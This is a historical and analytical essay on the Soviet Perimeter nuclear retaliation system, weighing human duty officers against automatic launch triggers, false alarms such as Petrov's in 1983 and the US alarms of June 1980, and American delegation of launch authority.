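The proposal may also have failed without anyone deciding that people should stay in control. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces translates Belyakov's complaint that the proposal had received no adequate attention. Kataev told Hines's colleagues that three or four men at the top made the main decisions on Soviet weapons, and did not always weigh the options first. When a committee of the missile forces backed a rail-mobile missile, Defence Minister Grechko disbanded the committee and rejected the missile, which Kataev estimated delayed it by ten to twelve years. The automatic trigger could also have been rejected because a powerful man disliked it or the people behind it.

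In Surikov's story, the trigger reached the chief of the General Staff and he refused it, which doesn't fit easily with neglect. The two accounts could still describe the same event, since a disappointed sponsor may call a refusal a lack of attention. Podvig's reading falls between them. He takes the document to show that the idea lacked sufficient support in the leadership, which is likely enough but goes further than Belyakov's sentence.

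Cost is a weak explanation. None of the witnesses mentions it, and the Soviet Union spent freely on missiles. Kataev said that it stockpiled as many as eight full loads of some submarine missiles, when one and a half would have been enough. He also recalled a factory director who begged the defence minister to take a few dozen missiles the army did not need, to keep his workers busy. A country that bought weapons on this scale could have paid for some sensors. Protected communications were harder to obtain, as Kalashnikov's complaints show, and a network of distant sensors would have needed them, though the version Kataev described, with sensors beside each command missile, would not have.

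Unfinished technology is a more plausible explanation. It is close to Danilevich's argument about error, but it implies that planners might have let a machine make the decision once the equipment improved. Better sensors would not have changed their minds if they objected to any machine deciding. Khalin's statement that the upgraded command post in the Urals can work in automatic mode suggests that later officers, at least, had no absolute objection. However, he was describing Russia after 2005, when the men who decided in the 1980s were no longer in charge.

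Secrecy may have been another obstacle, although no witness mentions it. Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary when the system was switched on. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States, even though their emphasis on retaliation might have been reassuring. A proposal that depended on telling the Americans about the most sensitive part of the command system would have been hard to get through the General Staff.

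The reasons people recalled after 1991 may also be self-serving. A retired general talking to an American had something to gain by presenting his side as too sensible to build a doomsday machine. Danilevich was on friendly terms with Hines, who called him a collaborator in the study. But Danilevich also admitted that the General Staff had suppressed its own findings on the effects of nuclear war and had planned for a first strike, so he was not simply protecting its reputation. Not everyone thought restraint was the flattering answer, either, since Korobushin boasted that the machine existed.

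### How strong the evidence is for each reason

The danger of a false launch is the best-supported reason for keeping the officers. Danilevich was in a position to know the General Staff's thinking, he was talking about automatic retaliation, and a recording of his words survives. But his account is one man's recollection, given about eight years after the decision if Hines's dating is right, and he did not describe a meeting or document in which anyone rejected automatic retaliation.

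The fear of an unauthorised launch is the next most likely reason. Khromov, Akhromeev and Danilevich all describe it, and the way the country stored its warheads is independent confirmation. But no witness gives it as the reason for rejecting the automatic trigger, and it favours officers over a circuit only if equipment kept the officers from firing early. Unfinished technology and neglect are about as likely. Belyakov's complaint, the only evidence from the time, supports neglect. The wish to have someone judge the situation is well documented for the leaders but hardly at all for the duty officers. There is almost no direct evidence for moral objections or cost. Several of these reasons could have worked together, since a general who worried about false launches would have had little incentive to rescue a proposal that was already failing.

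A written version of Korobushin's advice to Akhromeev would be the best evidence of why the planners kept duty officers. Burr and Savranskaya report that the American interviewers defended their method by saying that archives rarely show why officials made a decision. A recommendation to reject a design is a likely exception, because its author has to give reasons. If Korobushin cited false sensor readings, the document would confirm Danilevich's account. If he wrote that a crewed system was about to enter service and made the trigger unnecessary, then the planners kept the officers more because of timing than on principle. The technical specification for the reserve command post would show whether its crew could have sent a launch order before the equipment had confirmed an attack.

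## Whether the system relieved leaders of pressure to fire on a warning

Perimeter's defenders claim that it made Soviet leaders less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Thompson reported the argument in *Wired* in 2009, attributing it to Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov. A leader warned of incoming missiles may fear that if he waits to confirm the warning, he will die before he can order a reply. If he is sure that his country will retaliate without him, he can switch Perimeter on and wait. The officers in the reserve command post can send the launch order after his death if the warning is true, and have no reason to act if it is false and no bombs fall.

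In the KPBS interview that year, Thompson said that Perimeter's builders meant it to deter the Soviet Union itself from firing on a false warning, and that it was not a classic deterrent. An eclipse or a flock of geese might look like an American strike, and leaders might believe they had only ten minutes to decide. He thought the system "made us safer".

Yarynich may be right that Perimeter relieved leaders of pressure to fire on a warning, but the early history does not support his view that this was its purpose. According to missilery.info, the command missile began as an answer to jamming, and the government ordered it in 1974, when planners had already rejected launch on warning. Yarynich got the job of perfecting the partly automatic system only in 1984, according to West Hawaii Today. By then he would have known how officers expected to use it, but not necessarily why the government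 had wanted it ten years earlier.

### When waiting becomes the better choice

In a simple model of the argument, p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the warning is real, R is the value he places on retaliating, M is the harm from a mistaken launch, and s is the chance that retaliation still happens if he waits. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Firing at once gains R if the attack is real and costs M if it is not, so on average it is worth pR − (1 − p)M. Waiting costs nothing if the warning is false. If the attack is real, retaliation follows with probability s, so waiting is worth psR. Firing at once is therefore the better choice when

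pR(1 − s) > (1 − p)M

A leader deciding whether to fire on a warning weighs the retaliation he can expect to lose by waiting against the expected harm of a mistaken launch. Suppose he considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack. If waiting leaves a 30 percent chance of retaliation, firing is the better choice once he is more than about 93.5 percent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 percent, he has to be about 99 percent sure.

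With Perimeter, a leader needs odds of 100 to 1 that an attack is real before he fires, instead of about 14 to 1, so his evidence has to be about seven times as strong. Suppose that a real attack always sets off the alarm, and that a false alarm occurs on one day in a hundred. Without Perimeter, he would fire on the alarm if he had already put the chance of an attack that day above 1 in 8, whereas with it he would have to have thought an attack more likely than not. On an ordinary day, when he might put the chance at one in a million, the alarm should not persuade him to fire in either case.

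The range of warnings that Perimeter would change his mind about depends on how much he dreads a mistake:

| Cost of a mistaken launch (M), with R = 1 | Certainty needed to fire if s = 0.3 | Certainty needed to fire if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

If a leader thought a mistaken launch was only as bad as a successful retaliation was good, he would fire on fairly weak evidence without Perimeter but would need to be quite sure of an attack with it. A leader who thought a mistaken launch was a hundred times as bad as a successful retaliation was good would hardly ever fire on a warning, even without Perimeter. So the system would have done most to restrain a reckless leader who badly wanted revenge. Brezhnev does not seem to have been such a leader, since he trembled at launching dummy warheads in an exercise.

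### How much pressure there was to relieve

Podvig gives a reason to think that Soviet leaders could already wait without Perimeter. They had built their forces to ride out an attack and needed only a small share of them to be left afterward. In his view, this spared them the "use them or lose them" pressure to fire early. If they already had an 80 percent chance of retaliating after a wait and Perimeter raised it to 90 percent, how certain they had to be of an attack before firing on a warning would rise only from 98 to 99 percent.

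This reply depends on the surviving missiles receiving a launch order, which is the problem Perimeter was supposed to solve. Kalashnikov calculated that only 2 percent of the missiles could launch after a full attack, largely because of poor communications, which implies a much lower starting figure. Podvig also says that confidence in retaliation depends on the command system working. His argument therefore shows that the Soviet Union did not need to save all its missiles, but not that leaders felt sure they could reach the ones that survived.

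The two sides may also mean different things by Perimeter. Podvig uses the name for the command missiles and credits the wider procedure with letting leaders delay a decision until they had confirmation of an attack. Thompson includes the transfer of authority to the bunker. If that transfer is part of Perimeter, much of the benefit Podvig credits to the wider procedure is the same benefit Thompson credits to Perimeter.

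The move towards launch under attack in the early 1980s left leaders only minutes after the first explosions to order a launch. Perimeter could have helped most in those minutes, especially if one of the first explosions had destroyed Moscow. By then, however, leaders would no longer have doubted that the attack was real. Relieving the pressure on them at that point would have made retaliation more certain but done little to prevent a war over a false alarm.

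Launch on warning remained possible. Podvig describes it as technically available but extremely risky for the Soviet Union. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon the concept jointly and to stop holding exercises based on it. Dvorkin, a retired general of the missile forces, would probably not have asked for this if he thought that Perimeter, by then thirty years old, had removed the temptation. Russia's published nuclear doctrine of 2020 reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against its territory or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this provision to the massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and he thinks the basic procedure has stayed the same.

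### Trusting the system in time

Perimeter could reassure only a leader who knew about it and believed it would work. Chernenko was in office when it went on duty, and he died that March. Danilevich recalled that Chernenko did no work on nuclear planning, so it is doubtful that he had thought the matter through. No known account describes him, his successor Mikhail Gorbachev or anyone else deciding to wait because of Perimeter. Generals who pressed their leaders to fire would also have needed to know about it. Thompson said that the Soviet Union did not tell even its own arms negotiators, so few people knew, although everyone likely to be on an emergency call may have been among them.

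The officers in the bunker slightly weaken the reassurance Perimeter gives a leader, because they might refuse to launch. In the earlier illustration, three officers who each had a 10 percent chance of refusing would block a launch about 27 percent of the time if all three had to agree. That would cut the model's chance of retaliation from 90 to about 66 percent and lower the certainty at which the leader would fire from 99 to 96.7 percent. The crew's freedom to refuse guards against a mistaken launch by the system, but it also gives a leader who knows about it more reason to fire on a warning.

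Switching the system on also takes time, because the leaders must first agree on the preliminary command, which they would also need for an immediate launch. If they wait, they don't have to decide on the launch order itself, but they still have to agree on the preliminary command in the first few minutes, unless they have already switched the system on during a crisis.

American arguments for a similar arrangement suggest that the reasoning of Perimeter's builders was not merely self-serving. In a 2019 essay published by the Carnegie Endowment, James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that the time pressure of launching under attack could lead a president to leave a real attack unanswered or to respond to a false warning. He proposed letting the president order a delayed response, which he called "decide under attack". He thought the president needed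 help to wait even though the United States had submarines and far better early warning than the Soviet Union.

### The cost of an easy step

The preliminary command launches nothing, so leaders can issue it on evidence too weak to justify firing. This makes it easier for them to wait, but they are also likely to issue it more often than they would order a launch, and each time they do, they meet one of the conditions for a launch.

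Suppose each mistaken activation of Perimeter has a 1 percent chance of ending in a launch. Over 20 such activations, the chance of at least one launch is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. This risk has to be compared with the one Perimeter replaces. If, without the system, there were a 5 percent chance over the same years that a leader would fire directly on a false warning, Perimeter would reduce the total risk only if leaders activated it by mistake no more than five times.

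For an alarm that lasts half an hour, 1 percent is probably far too high. A nuclear explosion and a loss of contact would both have to occur, or appear to occur, before the leaders learned that the warning was false. The figure is more plausible if the system stays on through weeks of crisis. Podvig notes that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long period of tension or conventional fighting. Conventional bombing could cut the links to Moscow, and a single accidental nuclear explosion, or a faulty report of several, would then meet the remaining condition. Activating the system could also frighten the other side if its intelligence services noticed Soviet forces becoming able to launch.

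There is no known case of Perimeter being activated by mistake. Podvig reports that alarms reached the General Staff's command centre fairly regularly, and that the warning system's operators understood how unreliable it was. None of the false alarms of 1978, March 1979 and 1983 led to a preliminary command. In the 1979 case, a computer processed the track of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. All three alarms happened before Perimeter went on duty, so they show only how cautious commanders were without it.

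The best-known incident after 1985 was on 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had given notice, but the radar's operators had apparently not received it. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal to talk to the military leadership. Podvig doubts this, because no knowledgeable, disinterested source confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officers showed Yeltsin the terminal only on the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin was telling the truth, no account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command.

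These cases are evidence that leaders would not activate the system at every alarm. They provide much less evidence about what leaders would do in a severe crisis, when they would already half expect an attack and switching the system on early would look most sensible.

### Ending a war after the leaders are dead

In the model, any retaliation is equally valuable to the leader, whoever orders it. But a leader who survives the first explosions can decide that they were an accident, answer with a few missiles, or hold most of his force back while he talks to the enemy. The duty officers could apparently only send the launch order or withhold it, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

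The attacker would also have trouble stopping the war if it had killed everyone with the authority to accept a ceasefire. Surviving Soviet missiles might launch while the attacker's diplomats were still looking for someone to negotiate with, and the attacker would probably fire again in reply.

A leader who cared about this would value retaliation by the reserve post less than retaliation under his own control. If he valued it half as much, and nothing else in the example changed, Perimeter would raise the certainty he needed before firing on a warning from 93.5 percent to only about 94.8 percent, and nearly all the restraint would disappear. The self-restraint argument is strongest for a leader who wants to be sure of revenge and cares little about what happens afterwards.

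An attacker who understood Perimeter would have had good reason to leave the Soviet leaders alive and their communications working. American planners had not been told about the system, so they lacked that reason. Under Presidential Directive 59, they may have been preparing the kind of attack most likely to leave the launch decision to the officers in the bunker.

### A secret system as a deterrent

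In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a "doomsday machine", a computer that would set off a stockpile of hydrogen bombs if it detected an attack, covering the planet in fallout. He accepted that some planners might find such a threat highly credible, but he did not recommend building one. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built such a machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber gets through and triggers it. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, points out that a doomsday machine is useless if its owner keeps it secret.

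Perimeter was much more limited than the device in the film, since it could launch only the missiles the country already had, and officers probably took the last step. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so the film's objection still applies. Perimeter could not have deterred an American government that had never heard of it from attempting a decapitation strike. Secrecy does not weaken the self-restraint argument in the same way, because a leader in Moscow could draw confidence from a system that Washington knew nothing about.

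Thompson offered this difference in purpose as one of three explanations for the secrecy. The others were Soviet habit and the risk that the Americans might have found a way to disable, trick or destroy a system they knew about. The difference explains why secrecy did relatively little harm, but it gave the Soviet leaders no reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would have left them just as confident and might also have deterred the Americans. Habit and the fear of sabotage are better explanations, although the Soviet government could have revealed that the system existed without saying where it was or how it worked. Thompson pointed out that the United States told the Soviet side about the command aircraft it kept in the air for the same purpose.

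Yarynich complained that it was stupid to hide a deterrent, which suggests that he wanted Perimeter to influence Washington as well as Moscow. This fits poorly with Thompson's view that it was not a classic deterrent. Yarynich also hoped that the two countries would share the secrets of their command systems, and was certain that this could lead to deterrence with far fewer warheads. He wanted missiles taken off high alert because he feared a mistaken launch. His position was consistent, because leaders who can count on retaliating later have less need to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. It also shows that he did not think Perimeter alone had removed the risk of a mistaken launch.

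Belyakov's 1985 proposal for a fully automatic system included a "notification to the adversary", which would have made the system a deterrent in Kahn's sense. Podvig presumes the notice would have discouraged a decapitation strike. But Soviet leaders would have sent it when they activated the system, in the middle of a crisis, when the Americans could not have verified it and might have taken it as a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. An announcement in peacetime would have given the Americans time to study the claim. Podvig is not sure they would have believed any explanation of Soviet procedures, since they had viewed the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first with considerable scepticism.

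American intelligence may have known more than Moscow intended. RBC, citing the 1993 *New York Times* article, states that American intelligence learned of the system by detecting the two test launches of November 1984. This goes beyond Blair's report, in which the test seemed unremarkable at the time. Thompson found that George Shultz, the secretary of state when the system went on duty, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had not believed such a system existed until he showed them evidence. Some analysts may have guessed the truth, but the system could act as a deterrent only if the people making the decisions knew about it.

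### Karakayev and Medvedev

The secrecy had largely ended by 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, spoke to the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. According to *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, he said that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty, and that its missiles could relay a retaliatory order to launchers that could not otherwise be reached. He confirmed only the communication system, and did not say who would decide to send the order or whether a machine could.

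In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with President Donald Trump, who had told him to watch his words. Medvedev answered using the system's more frightening name, saying Trump should remember how dangerous the legendary "Dead Hand" could be, according to *Medvedev podsjetio Trampa na ruski sistem "Mrtva ruka"* in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. According to the headline, the system launches nuclear weapons even without a decision by Vladimir Putin, which leaves out the preliminary command. A vague threat like this can deter by letting people imagine something worse than the truth, but it also leads them to believe that nobody is in control.

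Medvedev's remark is poor evidence of how Russia would use Perimeter, because he does not command the nuclear forces and he makes such threats regularly. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he wrote that Russia sometimes has an "obligation to use nuclear weapons". But Trump responded to the exchange in August 2025 by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions". He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons, and American missile submarines could already reach Russia from their usual patrol areas, so the order may have changed little at sea. Still, he answered a boast about guaranteed retaliation with a military move, and a Soviet notice that the system was on might have drawn the same kind of response in a real crisis.

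## How much protection an officer at the end of the chain gives

Once the leaders had sent the preliminary command and stopped communicating, the duty officers in the reserve command post were the last people who could stop a mistaken launch. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions held, they were like the circuit wired to the red light in Podvig's comparison, and could change the outcome only by making a mistake or disobeying.

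The usual reply is that a person can notice something the launch conditions leave out. Explosions and dead communication links suggest that an enemy has attacked and destroyed the government, but both could occur without an attack. An officer might realise that something was wrong in a case where a circuit would launch.

However, designers could build some of this caution into the circuit. To guard against a single accidental explosion, they could make the equipment wait until it detected twenty. The officer is therefore most useful in situations nobody foresaw, and even then he needs evidence beyond the sensor lights and the freedom to act on it.

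### Stopping false launches without blocking real ones

Suppose the equipment wrongly indicates that all the conditions hold once in every 1,000 times the leaders switch the system on. A circuit would then launch by mistake ten times in 10,000 activations. The table uses invented figures to compare the circuit with different crews.

| Who acts on the signal | Mistaken launches per 10,000 activations | Genuine orders that fail |
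|---|---|---|
| A circuit | 10 | None |
| Officers who see only the same lights and always act on them | 10 | None |
| Officers who catch 90% of false signals and obey every genuine one | 1 | None |
| Three officers who must all agree, cannot tell false from genuine, and each refuse 10% of the time | About 7 | 27% |

Officers who could recognise most false signals would make the system ten times safer. If they couldn't tell false signals from genuine orders, their refusals would block the same share of genuine orders as false ones, so a crew would have to refuse nine in ten genuine orders to bring mistaken launches down to one in 10,000.

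Good evidence would reduce this trade-off but not remove it. An officer who looks hard for signs of a false alarm will sometimes find them during a real attack, when instruments are failing and readings conflict. Commanders who wanted retaliation to be certain had a reason to train their crews not to look too hard for such signs.

Several reserve posts could hold launch authority at the same time. This would make retaliation more certain, because any one of them could order it, but it would also weaken the protection against a mistaken launch. If three posts received the same false signal and each crew independently had a 90 percent chance of catching it, at least one would send the order 27 percent of the time. Mistaken launches would fall from ten to about three, compared with one if there were only a single post.

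### One explosion in Moscow

In a 2007 Slate article, the American journalist Ron Rosenbaum asked whether an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Russia could set off the system. He accepted Blair's account that a person had to push the final button, but reported that Blair did not expect that person "to suddenly turn peacenik".

Rosenbaum's own reporting gives a little more reason for hope. Years earlier, he had interviewed American missile crews in their underground posts and found them sceptical about their mission and the machinery, even though Blair, who had once served in such a crew, described the training as an attempt to turn them into automatic button-pushers. One man told Rosenbaum that a single officer could use a spoon and a piece of string to get around the rule that two people must turn their keys together. Requiring several officers to agree protects against a rogue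 launch only if the equipment enforces the requirement.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, describes a similar case in detail. In his scenario, Russian leaders switch the system on during a crisis with the United States, which lets an official in a bunker near Moscow launch. Heavy traffic and apparent cyberattacks are already disrupting the bunker's links to headquarters. Two days later, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington, and two minutes after that a second one explodes in the Moscow region.

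The official feels the blast. His console registers a nuclear explosion and shows that he has lost contact with headquarters. He has also lost ordinary radio and television, so he does not know about Washington, which is what would most likely make him doubt that the Americans attacked. For the next hour he can fire at the United States, but he has no way to find out more.

Several things would have to go wrong for this to happen, since one bomb might have left some communication links working or might not have been enough to meet the equipment's criteria. But if all the conditions held, the outcome would depend on the officers, because the leaders, who might have treated a single explosion as an accident, would be dead or cut off.

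No published account describes the instruments in a reserve post, so what its officers could have known beyond the sensor lights is partly guesswork. These are the likeliest possibilities:

| What the officers might know | What it could suggest after one explosion | Could a circuit use it? |
|---|---|---|
| How tense relations were before contact failed | An attack is more likely in a crisis than in calm | Only if someone entered it as a setting |
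| Whether a missile warning came first | No warning could mean an accident or a bomb that someone had smuggled in | Yes, with a link to the warning system |
| The number of explosions | A full attack would normally cause many | Yes, with a counter |
| Which other links still work | Replies from distant bases would show that much of the country was intact | Yes |
| What has happened since | Hours without another explosion would count against an attack | Yes, with a timer |
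| The condition of the equipment | A recent fault would make a reading suspect | Only for faults that designers foresaw |

Designers could have wired most of these clues into a circuit, but an officer could weigh them together and consider one that nobody had thought to include. It is unclear how many clues he would have had. Barrett assumes that some of the bunker's links to the nuclear forces survive the blast, whereas Hoffman describes officers with no communication with the outside world.

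Even with all six clues, officers might not have been able to tell whether an attack had begun. The decapitation strike that Soviet planners feared could also have started with an explosion in Moscow, perhaps from an undetected cruise missile. Waiting would have helped most, because further explosions would confirm an attack. Officers could have waited under the older plan of riding out an attack, but not if they had to launch while warheads were still arriving.

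Unlike a circuit, a person can also bring fears to the decision. Barrett points out that operators who knew about cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulse weapons designed to disrupt communications might mistake an ordinary breakdown for part of an American nuclear strike.

An officer's judgment would depend heavily on how likely he thought an attack was before the lights came on. Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a 1 in 50 chance that a real attack meets the system's conditions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that something else meets them. An officer who sees all the lights come on should then be about 95 percent sure that the attack is real. If the leaders had switched the system on by mistake in a calm period, when the chance of a real attack was 1 in 100,000 and the other chance was unchanged, he should be only about 1 percent sure. An officer who knew which situation he was in could therefore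 judge far better than one who knew only the readings.

Barrett models a mistaken launch as a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause an accident. These events are a crisis, the activation of the system, false signs of an attack and the officer's decision to let the launch proceed. Their probabilities multiply, so an officer who stopped nine mistaken launches in ten would reduce the risk as much as leaders who activated the system a tenth as often. But he would have to stop them during a crisis serious enough for the leaders to have activated the system, when he would be most inclined to believe that an attack was under way.

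Barrett's analysis also includes meteorites as a possible cause of false signs. He cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode worldwide with the force of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet Union covered about 4 percent of the earth's surface, so one would have exploded over it roughly every three years. The flash and pressure wave can resemble those of a small nuclear weapon. But an explosion high in the air shakes the ground only weakly, so seismic sensors should help to rule it out.

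An officer could not do much to correct this kind of error. In October 1990, American satellites detected a possible nuclear explosion over the Pacific, and the Defense Department took several months to establish that it was an asteroid. An officer in a bunker, with an hour and no outside contact, could hardly have identified it. An unbroken link to Moscow would give better protection, because the decision would not fall to him.

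### How people responded to earlier false signals

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, who takes the story from Yarynich's book, the order apparently went to about thirty command centres, from the central command post of the missile forces down to individual divisions. One division put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

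In 2026, Podvig called the order in this episode an erroneous preliminary command, using Yarynich's term. But he had explained in his 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term in a different sense, and that this was only an order to raise readiness in a crisis.

The episode shows that Soviet officers did not obey every order a machine sent them. It is weaker evidence about the officers in a reserve post, because this order arrived in peacetime, the command centres could presumably contact one another, and a short delay in going on alert would have done little harm even if the order had been genuine.

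The division that obeyed also matters, because a single unit that obeys a mistaken launch order could start a nuclear war. If each of thirty centres had an independent 1 in 30 chance of obeying a mistaken order, at least one would obey about 64 percent of the time. This does not matter much when the order only raises readiness.

#### Petrov and the alarm of 1983

Podvig agrees that Petrov judged correctly in September 1983 that the American missiles on his computer were not real, but he thinks the popular story that this saved the world exaggerates the danger. Three higher command centres stood between Petrov and the leaders, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the alarm as a real attack. Even if they had done so, he argues, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions.

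Blair, by contrast, thought that leaders told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig has better evidence about the procedure, but the procedure technically allowed launch on warning, and no document can show what frightened leaders would have done that autumn.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm matter more here than whether he prevented a war. The computer reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. He doubted the alarm because there was no visual confirmation, and because he believed that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the United States would not begin one with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

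He was also unusually well qualified to doubt this computer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's software. The military had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Another duty officer might have known much less about its faults.

Petrov's case therefore shows what discretion can achieve at the first step, when an officer knows the machine, has a second source of information and can report to people who will make their own checks. If Petrov had been wrong, the radars might still have detected the missiles. An officer in the reserve post might have had none of these advantages, and nobody could have corrected him after he sent the order.

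#### The American alarms of June 1980

American officers took longer to end a series of false alarms in 1980. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from declassified documents and a Senate report, which disagree on some details. The officers had one kind of display that showed data directly from satellites and some radars, and another that showed an analysis of the data from all the sensors, sent from NORAD, the North American warning command.

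At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Within another minute, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The crews soon shut down the engines, but the false numbers reappeared. At one point a display, probably the one at the Pentagon, apparently showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

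According to the Senate report, every command post was convinced the data were wrong. Even so, at 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon called a more senior conference to assess the threat, and two minutes later the Pacific command's airborne command post took off. The alert ended after 33 minutes. When the fault returned on 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone had reason to distrust the displays by then. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

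Engineers traced the fault to a 47-cent computer chip that was inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD. NORAD constantly sent messages reporting the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the circuits worked, so a feature meant to reveal faults had created a new way for the system to fail.

Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, but still gave considerable weight to a display of random numbers. He suggests that a checklist with an option for distrusting the display might have helped. The Senate report was less critical. It described the senior conference as a way to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and the decision to send the crews to their aircraft as not unreasonable.

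The officers seem to have followed the display too readily, but they took only precautions they could reverse. Nobody called the highest-level conference, which would have brought in the president. This suggests that people may be more willing to accept a doubtful signal when the next step seems to carry little risk. Soviet leaders could have seen the preliminary command the same way.

Officers at the reserve post might have taken more care than the American duty officers, because the last step there was irreversible. But the Americans could telephone NORAD and compare its analysis with their own sensor data. Without a similar check, even cautious officers at the reserve post could have failed to recognize a false signal.

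### Automation before the last step

The same doubt applies earlier in the sequence, where Podvig thinks automation is most worrying. He argues that having people assess warnings and issue the preliminary command may make no difference if they simply accept a computer's result.

Mistakes have far more opportunities to occur at the warning stage. According to Podvig's account of the American alarms, the warning centres held about 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year in 1979 and 1980 over signals from their sensors, and judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be potential threats to North America. By contrast, nobody has reported a case in which all three conditions held at a Soviet or Russian reserve post.

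Podvig writes that a move towards launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous. His concern about early automation therefore applies more strongly to a country that launches on warning than to one that waits for explosions before it fires.

Artificial intelligence could make a mistaken assessment harder to challenge. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the June 1980 display had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of the numbers. Officers could still telephone NORAD, but the call might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. In 1980, NORAD could compare the false numbers with what the sensors had detected. A similar check on an AI system would require people who could read the sensor data without its help and had enough time to do so.

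Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Some officers in the incidents of the 1970s and 1980s resisted it and others gave in to it. These incidents cannot show how often officers overrule a machine when they have only minutes, because the officers had different information and different amounts of time, and none of them was deciding whether to launch. To measure the effect of time pressure, an experiment would have to give comparable crews the same mixture of true and false warnings, vary the deadline, and record how often they rejected each kind of warning.

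A more reliable warning system would not necessarily let fewer false alarms past its operators. Podvig thinks that Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew how unreliable their equipment was. Suppose an old system gives 100 false alarms and its operators catch 99 percent of them, so one gets through. If a better system gives only ten, but its operators have come to trust it and catch only 80 percent, two get through.

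## How other governments have divided the decision between leaders, officers and machines

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if its owner can always fire it, even after a surprise strike, but it must never fire by accident or without a proper order. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. In his 2017 testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, he explained that a measure that helps meet one requirement can undermine the other. For example, a coded lock that keeps a thief from using a warhead also stops a loyal commander who cannot reach whoever holds the code. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third requirement: political leaders want far stricter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones.

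A government that fears a decapitation strike has three remedies: protecting its leaders and their communications, giving officers authority to act without them, and building a machine that launches missiles by itself.

If the leader dies despite being protected, someone must be able to replace him in time. The American line of succession runs through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and the cabinet. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage a nuclear war. A plan that passed command to the next official whenever a communications link failed could also leave the country with several acting presidents once the links were restored.

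Delegation fails if an officer abuses or misreads his authority. He must have everything needed to give a valid order, so he can make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Giles David Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command systems, argues that states endanger stability if they delegate early in a crisis. Automatic launch removes the risk of a disloyal officer, but one false reading could start a war with nobody able to stop it.

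### American commanders with advance authority

In the 1950s, the United States chose to delegate some authority to use nuclear weapons to military commanders. President Dwight Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959, which Burr (2001) published after a long effort to have them declassified. Eisenhower insisted that only six or seven top commanders read the instructions and that each certify he had shown them to nobody else. They included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

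How much a commander could do depended on the attack. According to the National Security Archive, he could fire nuclear weapons at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles at the United States, without consulting the president. In other cases he had to make every effort to consult the president, short of endangering his command. The head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack Soviet territory if Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and he could not reach the president. After an attack on American forces abroad, a commander could strike the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

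The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which the State Department has published with large gaps, sets two conditions for a commander to retaliate after an attack on the United States. Procedures approved by the president must have confirmed that a nuclear attack had occurred, and the commander must have been unable to reach the Joint Chiefs. These closely match two of Perimeter's three conditions, explosions and lost contact. The third was the leader's authorization, which a Soviet leader would have given during an alarm or a crisis, whereas American commanders held theirs for years in peacetime.

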